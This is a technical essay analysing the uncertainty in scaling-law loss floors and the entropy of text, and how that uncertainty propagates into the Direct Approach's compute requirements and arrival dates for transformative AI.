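For each set, they ran the standard fit from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for the constants that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run while matching the data at least as well as that fit. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two resulting curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

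Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible, so many other fits could match them. More starting points generally narrowed the spread, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 points happened to do better than the grid of 3,125. The search may also have understated the spread, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves by local search and may have missed wider ones. They also counted only fits at least as good as the standard one, although noise in the losses means the true curve could fit slightly worse.

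The reported spread is in compute, not in floors, but a calculation connects the two. Suppose two curves share DeepMind's loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP, but one has a floor of 1.5 nats and the other a floor of 1.9. The curve with the higher floor reaches a loss of 1.99 at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the other reaches it with about an eleventh of the compute. A 14-fold spread would therefore correspond to an uncertainty of a little over 0.4 nats in the floor, although differences in slope could produce some of the spread. To come within 0.0058 nats of their own floors, the curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.9 need 10^40.0 and 10^29.2 FLOP respectively, so an ambiguity of one order of magnitude at 300 times the training range grows to nearly eleven at the Direct Approach's target.

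An artificial example in the same paper is even more worrying, because the true curve is known. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from a curve with no floor, only a slope that becomes shallower partway along, and added 2 percent noise. They then fitted a power law with a floor. At 300 times the range, two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12 percent differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Every fit within 1 percent of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at that point, but the true value is 0.045. The formula can match the change in slope only by levelling off, so all the good fits include a floor that does not exist and predict too high a loss.

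### Dropping the floor and moving it

The 2026 studies that changed the floor deliberately and refitted the rest show how much about it the data can determine.

A curve without a floor fits the data badly. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, removing the floor raised the squared error on the Pythia models almost tenfold, so the data clearly show that the curve bends.

A small shift in the floor is much harder to rule out. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* estimates a floor of 0.403 nats for text that accompanies images. Moving that floor by up to 10 percent in either direction raised the squared error by at most 27 percent. The fit has twelve data points and five constants, so an increase of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The data therefore can't distinguish a floor of 0.36 nats from one of 0.44, and each of those is about 0.04 nats from the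 best value, which is seven times the Direct Approach's gap.

The exponents of the study's two model designs changed across that range, but the difference between them stayed at 0.077 to 0.078. Comparing two curves on the same text is safer than extrapolating either one, because an error in the floor affects both in much the same way.

### What would narrow the range

More runs of the same size would reduce the uncertainty slowly, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. Cutting the replication's standard error from 0.03 nats to 0.0058 would take about 6,400 runs instead of 240. Even then, the result would hold only for the Chinchilla formula, and the Meta results show that the choice of formula matters a lot.

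Larger runs are much more informative. The next table shows two curves with the same loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP but different floors.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss if the floor is 1.7 | Loss if the floor is 1.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.125 | 2.130 | 0.006 |
| 10^23 | 2.001 | 2.018 | 0.018 |
| 10^24 | 1.913 | 1.944 | 0.031 |
| 10^25 | 1.851 | 1.895 | 0.045 |
| 10^26 | 1.807 | 1.863 | 0.056 |

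A run at 10^25 FLOP separates the two floors about eight times as well as one at 10^22. Developers already train at the larger scale. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* estimates about 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But a run extends the curve only if it uses the same text, tokenizer and training method as the smaller ones, and developers change all three between generations. The Delphi runs are a better example to follow. Besides the 81 small runs, they include seven larger ones of up to 10^23 FLOP, which researchers can use to test an extrapolation across a factor of 300. To fix the floor to within the target gap, though, researchers would have to determine the loss to within about 0.003 nats, even with a run at 10^26 FLOP.

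Joint fits use the available runs more efficiently. If two model designs learn from the same text, and both could in principle predict it perfectly, they should share a floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* therefore fits one floor to both designs using all twelve points, rather than a separate floor to each design's six. With separate floors, the fit could attribute differences to the floors that are really due to the slopes. The paper calls the shared floor a structural assumption and does not claim that its runs identify the limit.

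Finally, researchers could report how the errors in their constants are related. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) does this for its scaling law by resampling its runs 1,500 times, refitting the law each time and plotting every pair of constants against each other. The plots show which constants can offset changes in one another and which the data determine separately.

A list of standard errors doesn't show how the fitted constants vary together. In the Chinchilla replication, β has a standard error of 0.02. If a forecaster raises β by that much and leaves B unchanged, the data term at 100 billion tokens drops from 0.197 to 0.119 nats, and the law predicts losses nearly 0.08 nats below the measured ones. In the actual fits, B rises with β and cancels most of the change. A forecaster can preserve this link by calculating a compute requirement from the full set of constants in each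 of the 4,000 resampled fits.

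## Whether the fitted floor is the entropy of text

The Direct Approach needs E to equal H to within its target gap of 0.0058 nats per token. Even if someone ran enough large experiments to find exactly where the loss of a family of models levels off, that level could still differ from the entropy of the text. Call the level L∞. The mismatch then has two parts:

E − H = (L∞ − H) + (E − L∞)

No predictor can have an average loss below H, so L∞ − H is never negative. It is positive if the models lack information or computing power that a perfect predictor would use. E − L∞ is the error in estimating L∞ from smaller runs, and it can be positive or negative.

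### The case for equality

Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted the Chinchilla law, interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, and Barnett has defended that interpretation with an argument about limits. One way to define the entropy of a language is as the value that average surprise approaches as predictors improve and gain capacity. Taking N and D to infinity in a scaling law is much the same procedure. If the models are flexible enough to represent any predictor, and training finds the best one, the limit is H.

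Later derivations of scaling laws use the same idea. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law that includes the Chinchilla formula as a special case. The floor in this law is the entropy of the output given the input. Conditioning on the input weakens the result, because this entropy counts anything missing from the input as randomness, even if a longer input could supply it.

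Critics of the Direct Approach object that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach, and that a different setup would have a different floor. Barnett accepts this but replies that E equals the entropy of text if the class of models is rich enough. He concedes that DeepMind's class probably was not, partly because its models could take only a limited length of text into account.

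Two studies suggest that the loss at which models level off doesn't depend a great deal on architecture. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained several designs from scratch on the same text, including one that isn't a transformer. At short context lengths, the designs' losses approached the same curve. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, compared four models from different developers on C4, a large collection of web pages. Three of the four had almost identical losses when given more than 1,000 characters of context.

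Agreement between models is limited evidence that the fitted floor is the entropy of text, because models can share the same errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much of a model's reducible loss, its estimated distance to the floor, shows up as disagreement between models of the same kind. For three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, disagreement accounted for about 14 percent of the reducible loss, and the other 86 percent was common to all three. That estimate uses the highest floor the study considers plausible, and a lower floor would make the shared part larger.

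### Text outside the context window

The average loss of a model that reads n tokens at a time can't be lower than Hₙ, the entropy of the next token given the n before it. For example, if a paper gives a sample size of 412 on page 1 and repeats it on page 9, a model whose window starts on page 5 can't use the first mention to predict the second. More context never makes a perfect predictor worse, so Hₙ falls or stays level as n grows, and H is its limit. Finite context therefore makes E − H positive.

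Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast Hₙ falls. A trained model's loss with n tokens of context is an upper bound on Hₙ, so they trained on more and more text until the bounds stopped changing. The resulting bounds fell with n roughly as n^−0.325 on TinyStories, children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as n^−0.265 on Wikipedia articles. If the excess Hₙ − H follows the Wikipedia exponent, each doubling of the context removes 17 percent of it, and halving it takes about 14 times as much context. The measurements cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the researchers fitted the power law without a constant for H, so the fit doesn't show where the decline stops.

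Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on C4 was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. The smallest-budget model in their study has a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 9,000 characters, so a model like that runs out of context while more would still help. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, report the same pattern in long documents. They fixed a position in each document, gave models of up to 70 billion parameters different amounts of the preceding text, and scored the next 32 tokens. More distant text kept adding information at every length they measured.

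Lufkin and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how much a finite window could matter. If the benefit of extra context has the same form at every scale, the gain from doubling a window of length C is

(1 − 2^(−η))·K·C^(−η)

where K and η describe the text. The gain from extending the window without limit is K·C^(−η). Dividing one by the other, all the text beyond the window is worth 1/(1 − 2^(−η)) times as much as the next doubling. With the Wikipedia exponent of 0.265, that is about six times. If doubling a model's window would lower its loss by 0.01 nats per token, unlimited context would lower it by 0.06, ten times the target gap. For the total to stay below the target, the next doubling would have to be worth less than 0.001 nats.

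The existing curves are too noisy to show a benefit that small. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which builds a theory of such curves, the noise in the data at long context is about ±0.02 bits per character (±0.06 nats per token). A curve could therefore look flat while still falling by several times the target gap.

Training loss also averages over every position in the window, including the first few tokens, which have almost nothing before them. Under the same power law, the excess averaged across the window is about 1.36 times the excess at its end (1/(1 − 0.265)).

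The most extreme possibility is that H is zero. In 1990 Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit an entropy that falls as one over the square root of the context length and never levels off. Chinchilla's whole floor of 1.69 nats would then come from missing context. Hilberg's rule implies a tenfold drop between 100 and 10,000 characters, but Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline. They think the limit might still be zero, although the entropy of poems in their data does seem to approach a plateau.

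The limit at infinite context isn't quite the right quantity for the Direct Approach, though, because a judge who reads one paper can only use the text of that paper. A model whose window holds the whole paper has the same text, and some models already have windows that long. Llama 3.2, one of the four that Scheibner and colleagues tested, accepts 128,000 tokens. Longer windows can therefore remove most of this part of the mismatch for a real judge, but a floor fitted to models with short windows still includes it.

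### Patterns too hard to compute

H is defined for a predictor with unlimited computing power, but a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines an entropy for predictors with limited time. It considers programs that finish within the time limit and selects the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with it. The time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the encoded data alone.

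The two entropies can be very far apart. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from pure chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator turns k random bits into n, the string's ordinary entropy is k bits, but its time-bounded entropy is almost n. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, a perfect predictor would face 0.000256 bits of surprise per bit, and any practical one would face nearly a whole bit. (The theorem assumes that such generators exist. Cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.)

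Ordinary writing contains a little text like this, such as passwords and access keys on web pages. It also contains text that can be predicted but only with a lot of calculation, such as the answer to a long multiplication. Larger models do more calculation per token and will get some of these right, but DeepMind fitted its law to models of at most 16 billion parameters. Text that needs vastly more calculation than those models could do would have looked like noise in every run, so the fit would have counted it as part of the floor. Limited computation therefore also makes E − H positive. The theorem doesn't give the size of this effect for normal prose, where I expect it to be small.

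How much a judge could exploit this depends on whether checking is easier than predicting. Nobody can tell a real access key from an invented one by looking, so a judge can't catch a model that makes up keys. But if a page prints a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors, the number fully determines the factors. A model can't work them out as it writes, but a judge with a computer can quickly multiply the model's factors and catch the mistake. Scientific papers have milder versions of this, such as a table whose percentages have to follow from its counts.

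### The choice of formula

Context and computation affect the actual loss at which the models level off, while the formula affects only the estimate of that loss. The formula can push the fitted floor, E, above or below the entropy of text, H.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and fitted two formulas to the results. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.219. The other formula, the Farseer law, lets the exponents vary with the size of the model, and in place of a constant floor it has the term

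exp(−0.0047·N^0.239 − 0.8188)

Under the Farseer law, a model with a billion parameters would have a loss of about 0.23 after unlimited training data, and one with 100 billion would have a loss of about 0.06. This loss shrinks towards zero as models grow, so the same 117 runs are compatible with both a floor of 0.219 and a floor of zero. The Farseer law fits the runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 percent, against 1.03 percent for the law with a floor of 0.219.

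It also predicts better. Luo and colleagues trained three more models with a larger budget, about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP each:

| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| 150 | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| 424 | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.256 |

The Chinchilla law overestimated all three losses, as it would if its floor were too high. But the entropy of code can't be zero. Two programmers who solve the same problem choose different variable names and layouts, and, as Majumdar points out, this leaves some entropy in the tokens even if the specification fully determines what the program has to do. So the Farseer floor of zero is below H, and E − H is negative. Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling on code. A more cautious reading is that their runs are too small to show where the loss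 levels off.

The fitted E can also be too high. Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through its training and found that it quickly got close to its final loss at short context lengths, but improved much more slowly at long ones. When a formula has only one exponent for data, the fit can include some of this slowly declining loss in E.

### Web text and scientific papers

E = H can hold even though H differs between kinds of text, because each kind could have a fitted floor equal to its own entropy. But the differences make it risky to fit a scaling law to web pages and apply it to scientific papers, as the Direct Approach does.

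Loss can differ greatly even between texts that seem alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on 96 passages from C4, which dates from 2019, and on 96 similarly cleaned passages of web text from August 2026. GLM-4.5-Base, an open-weight Chinese model, had a loss of 0.417 nats per byte on the older text and 0.353 on the newer. At 4.5 characters per token, the difference is 0.29 nats per token, fifty times the target gap. Other models showed similar differences, so the texts themselves are mostly responsible.

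Scheibner and colleagues found much higher losses on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. Losses on scientific papers could be higher or lower than on web text. Their repeated terms and many stock phrases make them easier to predict, but their many measurements, names and citations make them harder.

Cagnetta and colleagues add that a model trained on one collection of text can't be expected to converge on the entropy of another. Even with unlimited parameters and data, a model trained on the web might still make predictions about scientific papers that are skewed slightly toward the style of web pages. Barnett agrees that using scaling data from a more relevant source, such as scientific papers, would improve the approach.

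Barnett has also answered the objection that important papers are unlike earlier ones, so a model could match the existing literature and only ever rehash it. He says he wants to measure how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long stretches, and he points out that language models can already write new things, such as poems. But entropy makes the objection harder to dismiss. An experiment's result depends on the world, so it is partly random to someone who has read only the text so far, and that randomness is part of H. A model that invents results with the right frequencies therefore has a gap of zero without discovering anything.

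### Estimates in one unit

The table compares Chinchilla's floor with other estimates of entropy, in bits per character (counting a byte as one character) and nats per token (assuming 4.5 characters per token). A ≤ marks a loss that a real predictor achieved.

| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, guessing game | One book, 100 characters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
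| Grassberger, compression | English, extrapolated | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Best compression of Wikipedia by January 2024 | One billion bytes, with markup | ≤ 0.86 | ≤ 2.7 |
| Chinchilla's floor | Mostly web pages and books | 0.54 | 1.69 |
| Floor from the Chinchilla replication | Same runs | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| Extrapolation from public models | Educational web pages, 512 bytes | 0.593 | 1.85 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | Educational web pages, 512 bytes | ≤ 0.638 | ≤ 1.99 |
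| Extrapolation from public models | C4, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.60) | 1.73 (1.44 to 1.88) |
| GLM-4.5-Base | C4, up to 1,024 tokens | ≤ 0.60 | ≤ 1.88 |
| Extrapolation from public models | Web text from 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) | 1.43 (1.17 to 1.50) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Web text from 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | ≤ 0.48 | ≤ 1.50 |

The older estimates are too rough to test E = H. According to Liu, who collected several of them, Grassberger used a compression program with a growing codebook of common strings. The program needed 1.82 bits per character at 6,000 entries, and Grassberger extrapolated to an infinite codebook to get 0.7. Liu also lists a 1955 study by Burton and Licklider at 0.7 to 1.3 bits per character, but the calculation uses a natural logarithm, so those figures are in nats. The range in bits is 0.95 to 1.9.

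The rows for public models come from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who needed a floor for their own analysis. Their figures of 0.593 and 0.638 are for FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational quality. The models had only 512 bytes of context, or a little over 100 tokens, and with so little context even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss than on whole documents. The extrapolated value and the best achieved one differ by 0.14 nats per token, about 24 times the target gap, and they treat both as possible floors.

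For the other two texts, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted 28 sets of models from five families. Each family had its own exponent, and all five shared one floor. They then tried other floors, refitted the curves each time, and kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26 percent of the best. On the 2026 web text, this left a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved 0.334, so the floor could not be higher than that, and they cut the range off there. By using a shared floor, they assumed that different families of models level off at the same loss, which is part of what a test of E = H would have to establish.

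DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved a loss of 0.48 bits per character on recent web text, so the entropy of that text can't be as high as 0.6, the bottom of Shannon's range and the target of Barnett's 2021 forecast. The loss is also below Chinchilla's floor of 0.54, but that doesn't refute the floor, since DeepMind's text was different and may have been harder to predict.

### The missing lower bound

A measured loss is an upper bound on H, because the KL divergence can't be negative. The bound requires text that is new to the model, since a model can have a loss far below H on a passage it has memorised. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore used pages from August 2026, although they note that new pages can still contain old quotations.

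Proving a lower bound on the entropy of text would require ruling out every better predictor, including ones nobody has thought of. If text came from a source with known rules, such as a Markov chain with known probabilities, a formula would give its entropy exactly. For a text whose source is unknown, the closest equivalent is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Liu explains why people can approach that length only from above. In principle, you could run every possible program in parallel and note the shortest one that has printed the text so far. The record would fall towards the true value, but you would never know whether a shorter program was about to finish. A general method for also approaching the value from below would let you decide whether any given program will ever stop, which is provably impossible.

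Finzi and colleagues cite an even stronger result, a theorem by Chaitin. Any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string needs a program longer than that. Almost all long strings need long programs, but nobody can prove this of a specific one, such as the contents of a library.

The lower end of Shannon's range isn't a reliable lower bound on the entropy of text, because it holds only for an ideal guesser. In Liu's counterexample, a text alternates between two symbols, so its entropy is zero, but the player deliberately guesses wrong first every time. The player always needs exactly two guesses, so Shannon's formula for the lower bound gives 2 bits per character.

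The average entropy of a model's own predictions can also look like a lower bound on its loss. Scheibner and colleagues found that the two closely matched at long context lengths for three of their four models, as they would if the model's probabilities were the true ones. But they also match for any well-calibrated model, meaning one whose 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though its loss is very high.

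### How large the mismatch could be

If the text DeepMind used has about the same entropy as C4, the C4 estimates put H between 1.44 and 1.88 nats per token. E is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the replication, so E − H could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.4 nats. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance that E and H agree to within 0.0058 nats would be roughly 2 percent.

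The true range probably extends further on the positive side, where E is above H, because the C4 figures come from models with at most 1,024 tokens of context, and longer context can only lower the entropy. If E exceeds H by more than the target gap, the fitted curve never reaches the target, however much compute is used. To rule this out, researchers would have to know H to within about 0.002 bits per character. Among the extrapolated floors in the table that have error estimates, the narrowest range is 0.1 bits wide.

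## From required compute to arrival dates

The forecast date is the year when effective compute first meets the requirement. Epoch AI calculates effective compute for each future year from three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since the base year

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add up when each is in orders of magnitude a year. If a different floor moves the requirement by Δ orders of magnitude, and supply grows by g orders a year, the date moves by

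Δ/g years

The same change in the floor therefore costs little time while supply is growing fast and a lot of time once growth slows.

### Growth rates in 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year (0.54 orders), and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year (0.17 orders). These two trends add up to 0.71 orders a year, about the same as the growth in compute.

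The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. For a loss target, this is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the usual estimates at a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 per year, for a fixed perplexity or a fixed score on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all factors of about 3 to 4 per year.

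Broader measures of ability give faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI concludes from it that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

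If the assumed entropy of text rises from 1.7 to 1.8 nats and the forecaster refits the curve, the Direct Approach's compute requirement falls by 2.7 orders of magnitude. The table converts that reduction into years.

| Situation | Compute (orders a year) | Algorithms (orders a year) | Years for 2.7 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend, tenfold algorithmic gain | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Current trend, sixfold gain | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
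| Current trend, gain at fixed perplexity | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip production | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Spending grows only as fast as the world economy | 0.18 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 3.7 to 4.7 |
| Same, and algorithmic progress slows | 0.18 | 0.12 | 9 |

On current trends, a floor 0.1 nats higher makes the date about two years earlier. If the target is an absolute loss, a higher floor delays the date instead. For a total loss of 1.85, switching from DeepMind's constants to the replicated ones adds 2.8 orders of magnitude to the required compute, or about two and a half years at the fixed-perplexity rates. If the entropy of text is below the fitted floor by more than the target gap, the target is also below that floor, so there is no arrival date at any rate of compute growth.

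The slower rows may apply fairly soon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they can still grow faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, which would tie their growth to chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

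Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects that they will reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run stops making economic sense. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold unless something else makes up the difference.

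Some leading developers already seem to be below the fivefold trend. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-4, trained more than three years earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Comparing two companies' models is crude, but it implies growth of at most about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, and with algorithms improving at the fixed-perplexity rate, a gain of 2.7 orders of magnitude takes about four years.

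#### When better algorithms change the slope

Effective compute treats better algorithms as a multiplier that is the same at every scale. If this year's methods are 100 times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^28. But many improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how much the size of this effect depends on how companies measure progress.

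An improvement like this raises the loss curve's exponent, which greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a distant target. Suppose new methods give no advantage at 10^22 FLOP and a hundredfold advantage at 10^26. If the multiplier then stays fixed at 100, the Direct Approach's requirement of 10^34 effective FLOP becomes 10^32 physical FLOP. If the advantage instead keeps growing at the same rate, the exponent rises from 0.155 to 0.232 and the target takes only 10^30 physical FLOP. Measuring a hundredfold gain at today's scale isn't enough to tell which case applies.

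Epoch AI thinks data quality may account for most of the measured software progress, partly because developers now train on synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Such text can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting what people write. For the Direct Approach, I would therefore use the fixed-perplexity rates rather than the tenfold rate.

### How Epoch AI's model produces its dates

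Epoch AI starts from a training run costing about $61 million in 2023 and lets spending grow until it reaches a limit, defined as a share of world output. The 80 percent interval for that share is 0.0137 to 1.46 percent. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.14 percent, or about $165 billion at 2023 output. In the current version of the model, spending roughly triples each year and reaches that level around 2030. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2 percent a year.

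That limit may not be far off in practice. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would pass $165 billion in about a year, though a single training run uses only part of that.

The model also caps algorithmic progress, at a median of about five orders of magnitude. Its starting rate of 0.4 orders a year comes from computer vision. Epoch AI then multiplies that rate by a factor for how well progress in vision carries over to transformative models. The median factor is 0.66, so the typical rate is about 0.27 orders a year, or 1.8-fold, which is slower than any of the 2026 estimates above.

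#### Rescaling and updating the requirement

Two adjustments reduce the effect of the assumed entropy before the model calculates any dates. One moves each compute requirement to 5/7 of its original distance from 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, which shrinks a change of 2.7 orders of magnitude to 1.9. At the fixed-perplexity rates, a 0.1-nat change in the assumed entropy then moves the date by 1.6 to 1.8 years.

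The other adjustment takes account of the fact that transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu considered deleting every requirement below the largest training run so far, but that would leave a sudden jump in probability just above it. Anyone who sees a run of 10^25 FLOP fall well short should also doubt requirements slightly above 10^25. They therefore treat arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. If T is the requirement and F the size of the largest run, the expected number of arrivals per year is

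(F/T)^0.3

Epoch AI's model weights each possible compute requirement by the chance that transformative AI would not have appeared yet if that requirement were correct. It counts eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The chance is 22 percent for a requirement of 10^25 FLOP, 82 percent for 10^28 and over 99 percent for 10^34, so the weighting removes most of the probability from low requirements and very little from high ones.

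The model is less sensitive to a higher floor than to a lower one, because a higher floor lowers the whole distribution of requirements and puts more of it in the range that the update discounts. I estimated this effect with a bell curve centred on 10^34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 6.9 orders of magnitude, which is what the staff's uncertainty about the slowdown and k implies. Moving the centre down by 2.7 orders lowers the updated median by 1.8, while moving it up by 2.7 raises the median by 2.1. If the rescaling follows, the downward shift shrinks further to 1.3 orders, or a little over a year at the fixed-perplexity rates.

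#### Why the median was 2033 and is now 2029

Epoch AI's page now gives a median arrival date of 2029, with a 57 percent chance by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. In May 2024 Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 and a 79 percent chance by 2100 from the same interactive model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) found a median of 2036 and an 80 percent chance by 2100, averaged over five runs of the model.

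Changes recorded in the page's change log probably explain the move to 2029. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its 80 percent interval for annual growth in spending from 34–91 percent to 146–246 percent, and its interval for algorithmic progress slightly, from 0.21–0.65 orders of magnitude a year to 0.244–0.775. The log doesn't list a median for each version, but Convergence Analysis's 79 percent is much closer to the figure from before the change than to the current 91, so its 2033 date most likely comes from the older growth rates.

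A rough calculation gives dates close to both. After rescaling, the central requirement is 10^31.4 FLOP, 6.4 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2023. With the older rates, and 0.17 orders a year for hardware, compute supply grows by about 0.67 orders a year and reaches the requirement in nearly ten years, around 2033. With the newer rates, it grows by about 0.91 orders a year and reaches the same requirement in seven years, in 2030. Revising the spending trend moved the median by more than a 0.1-nat change in the floor would at current growth rates.

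### Rerunning the forecast with the replicated law

After Epoch AI's researchers replicated the Chinchilla fit in 2024, Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a copy of the Direct Approach's Python notebook:

| Result | DeepMind's constants | Replicated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement (FLOP, nearest order of magnitude) | 10^36 | 10^34 |
| Median arrival date | 2054 | 2044 |
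| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Chance by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

Including the five outlying runs in the fit brought the dates forward further still.

This difference reflects a change in all five constants, including the rise in the floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. The floor cancels out of a gap target, so replacing only E would not have changed the dates. To see which constants mattered, I recalculated the compute required for the central gap of 0.0058 nats. Replacing only B and β, which describe the benefit of more data, lowers it from 10^34.0 to 10^32.0 FLOP. Also replacing A and α lowers it to 10^31.8 FLOP. The floor still affects the dates indirectly, because a fit with a higher floor needs a steeper data term to match the same training runs.

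A ten-year shift for about two orders of magnitude implies that compute supply is growing by only about 0.2 orders a year. At 2026 growth rates, the same increase would take less than two years, but the medians in the notebook fall in the 2040s and 2050s, when spending has probably reached its limit. Changing the floor therefore moves a forecast by more years if it starts with a high compute requirement than if it starts with a low one.

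Convergence Analysis warns against treating 2044 as a new Epoch AI forecast, since the notebook's results don't match the interactive model's. It suspects that the two use different estimates of the slowdown and k and generate the distribution of requirements differently. The rescaling alone would make a large difference, because it reduces 10^36 to 10^32.9.

Convergence Analysis also worries that researchers who relied on the original law may expect transformative AI later than DeepMind's data imply. This concern applies only to forecasts with a gap target.

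### How the other inputs compare

Convergence Analysis also varied the slowdown factor and k in the interactive model, starting from the median of 2033. I added the change in the central requirement that each variation implies.

| Change | Requirement before rescaling | Requirement after rescaling | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown interval of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | up 2.4 orders | up 1.7 orders | 2039 |
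| Ten times the k-performance | up 6.5 orders | up 4.6 orders | 2057 |
| Slowdown interval of 2 to 5 | up 7.9 orders | up 5.7 orders | 2076 |

Each extra order of magnitude of compute takes longer to reach than the last. After rescaling, an order of magnitude takes about three and a half years in the top row and about seven and a half in the bottom row. The intervals for the slowdown also narrowed, so the change in the central value doesn't explain the whole shift.

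Lowering the floor from 1.7 to 1.6 nats and refitting the curve would add 2.8 orders of magnitude to the required compute before rescaling. This is slightly more than the change in the top row, so it would probably delay the median by about seven years in this version of the model. That is a serious forecasting error, but the effect is much smaller than that of requiring the model to fool a judge for ten papers' worth of text instead of one. Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the update removes most of the low compute requirements.

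The growth rates matter about as much. Hadshar took the relevant rates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting competition, and left Epoch AI's compute requirement unchanged. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the inputs of the tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and to 2052 with the experts' inputs.

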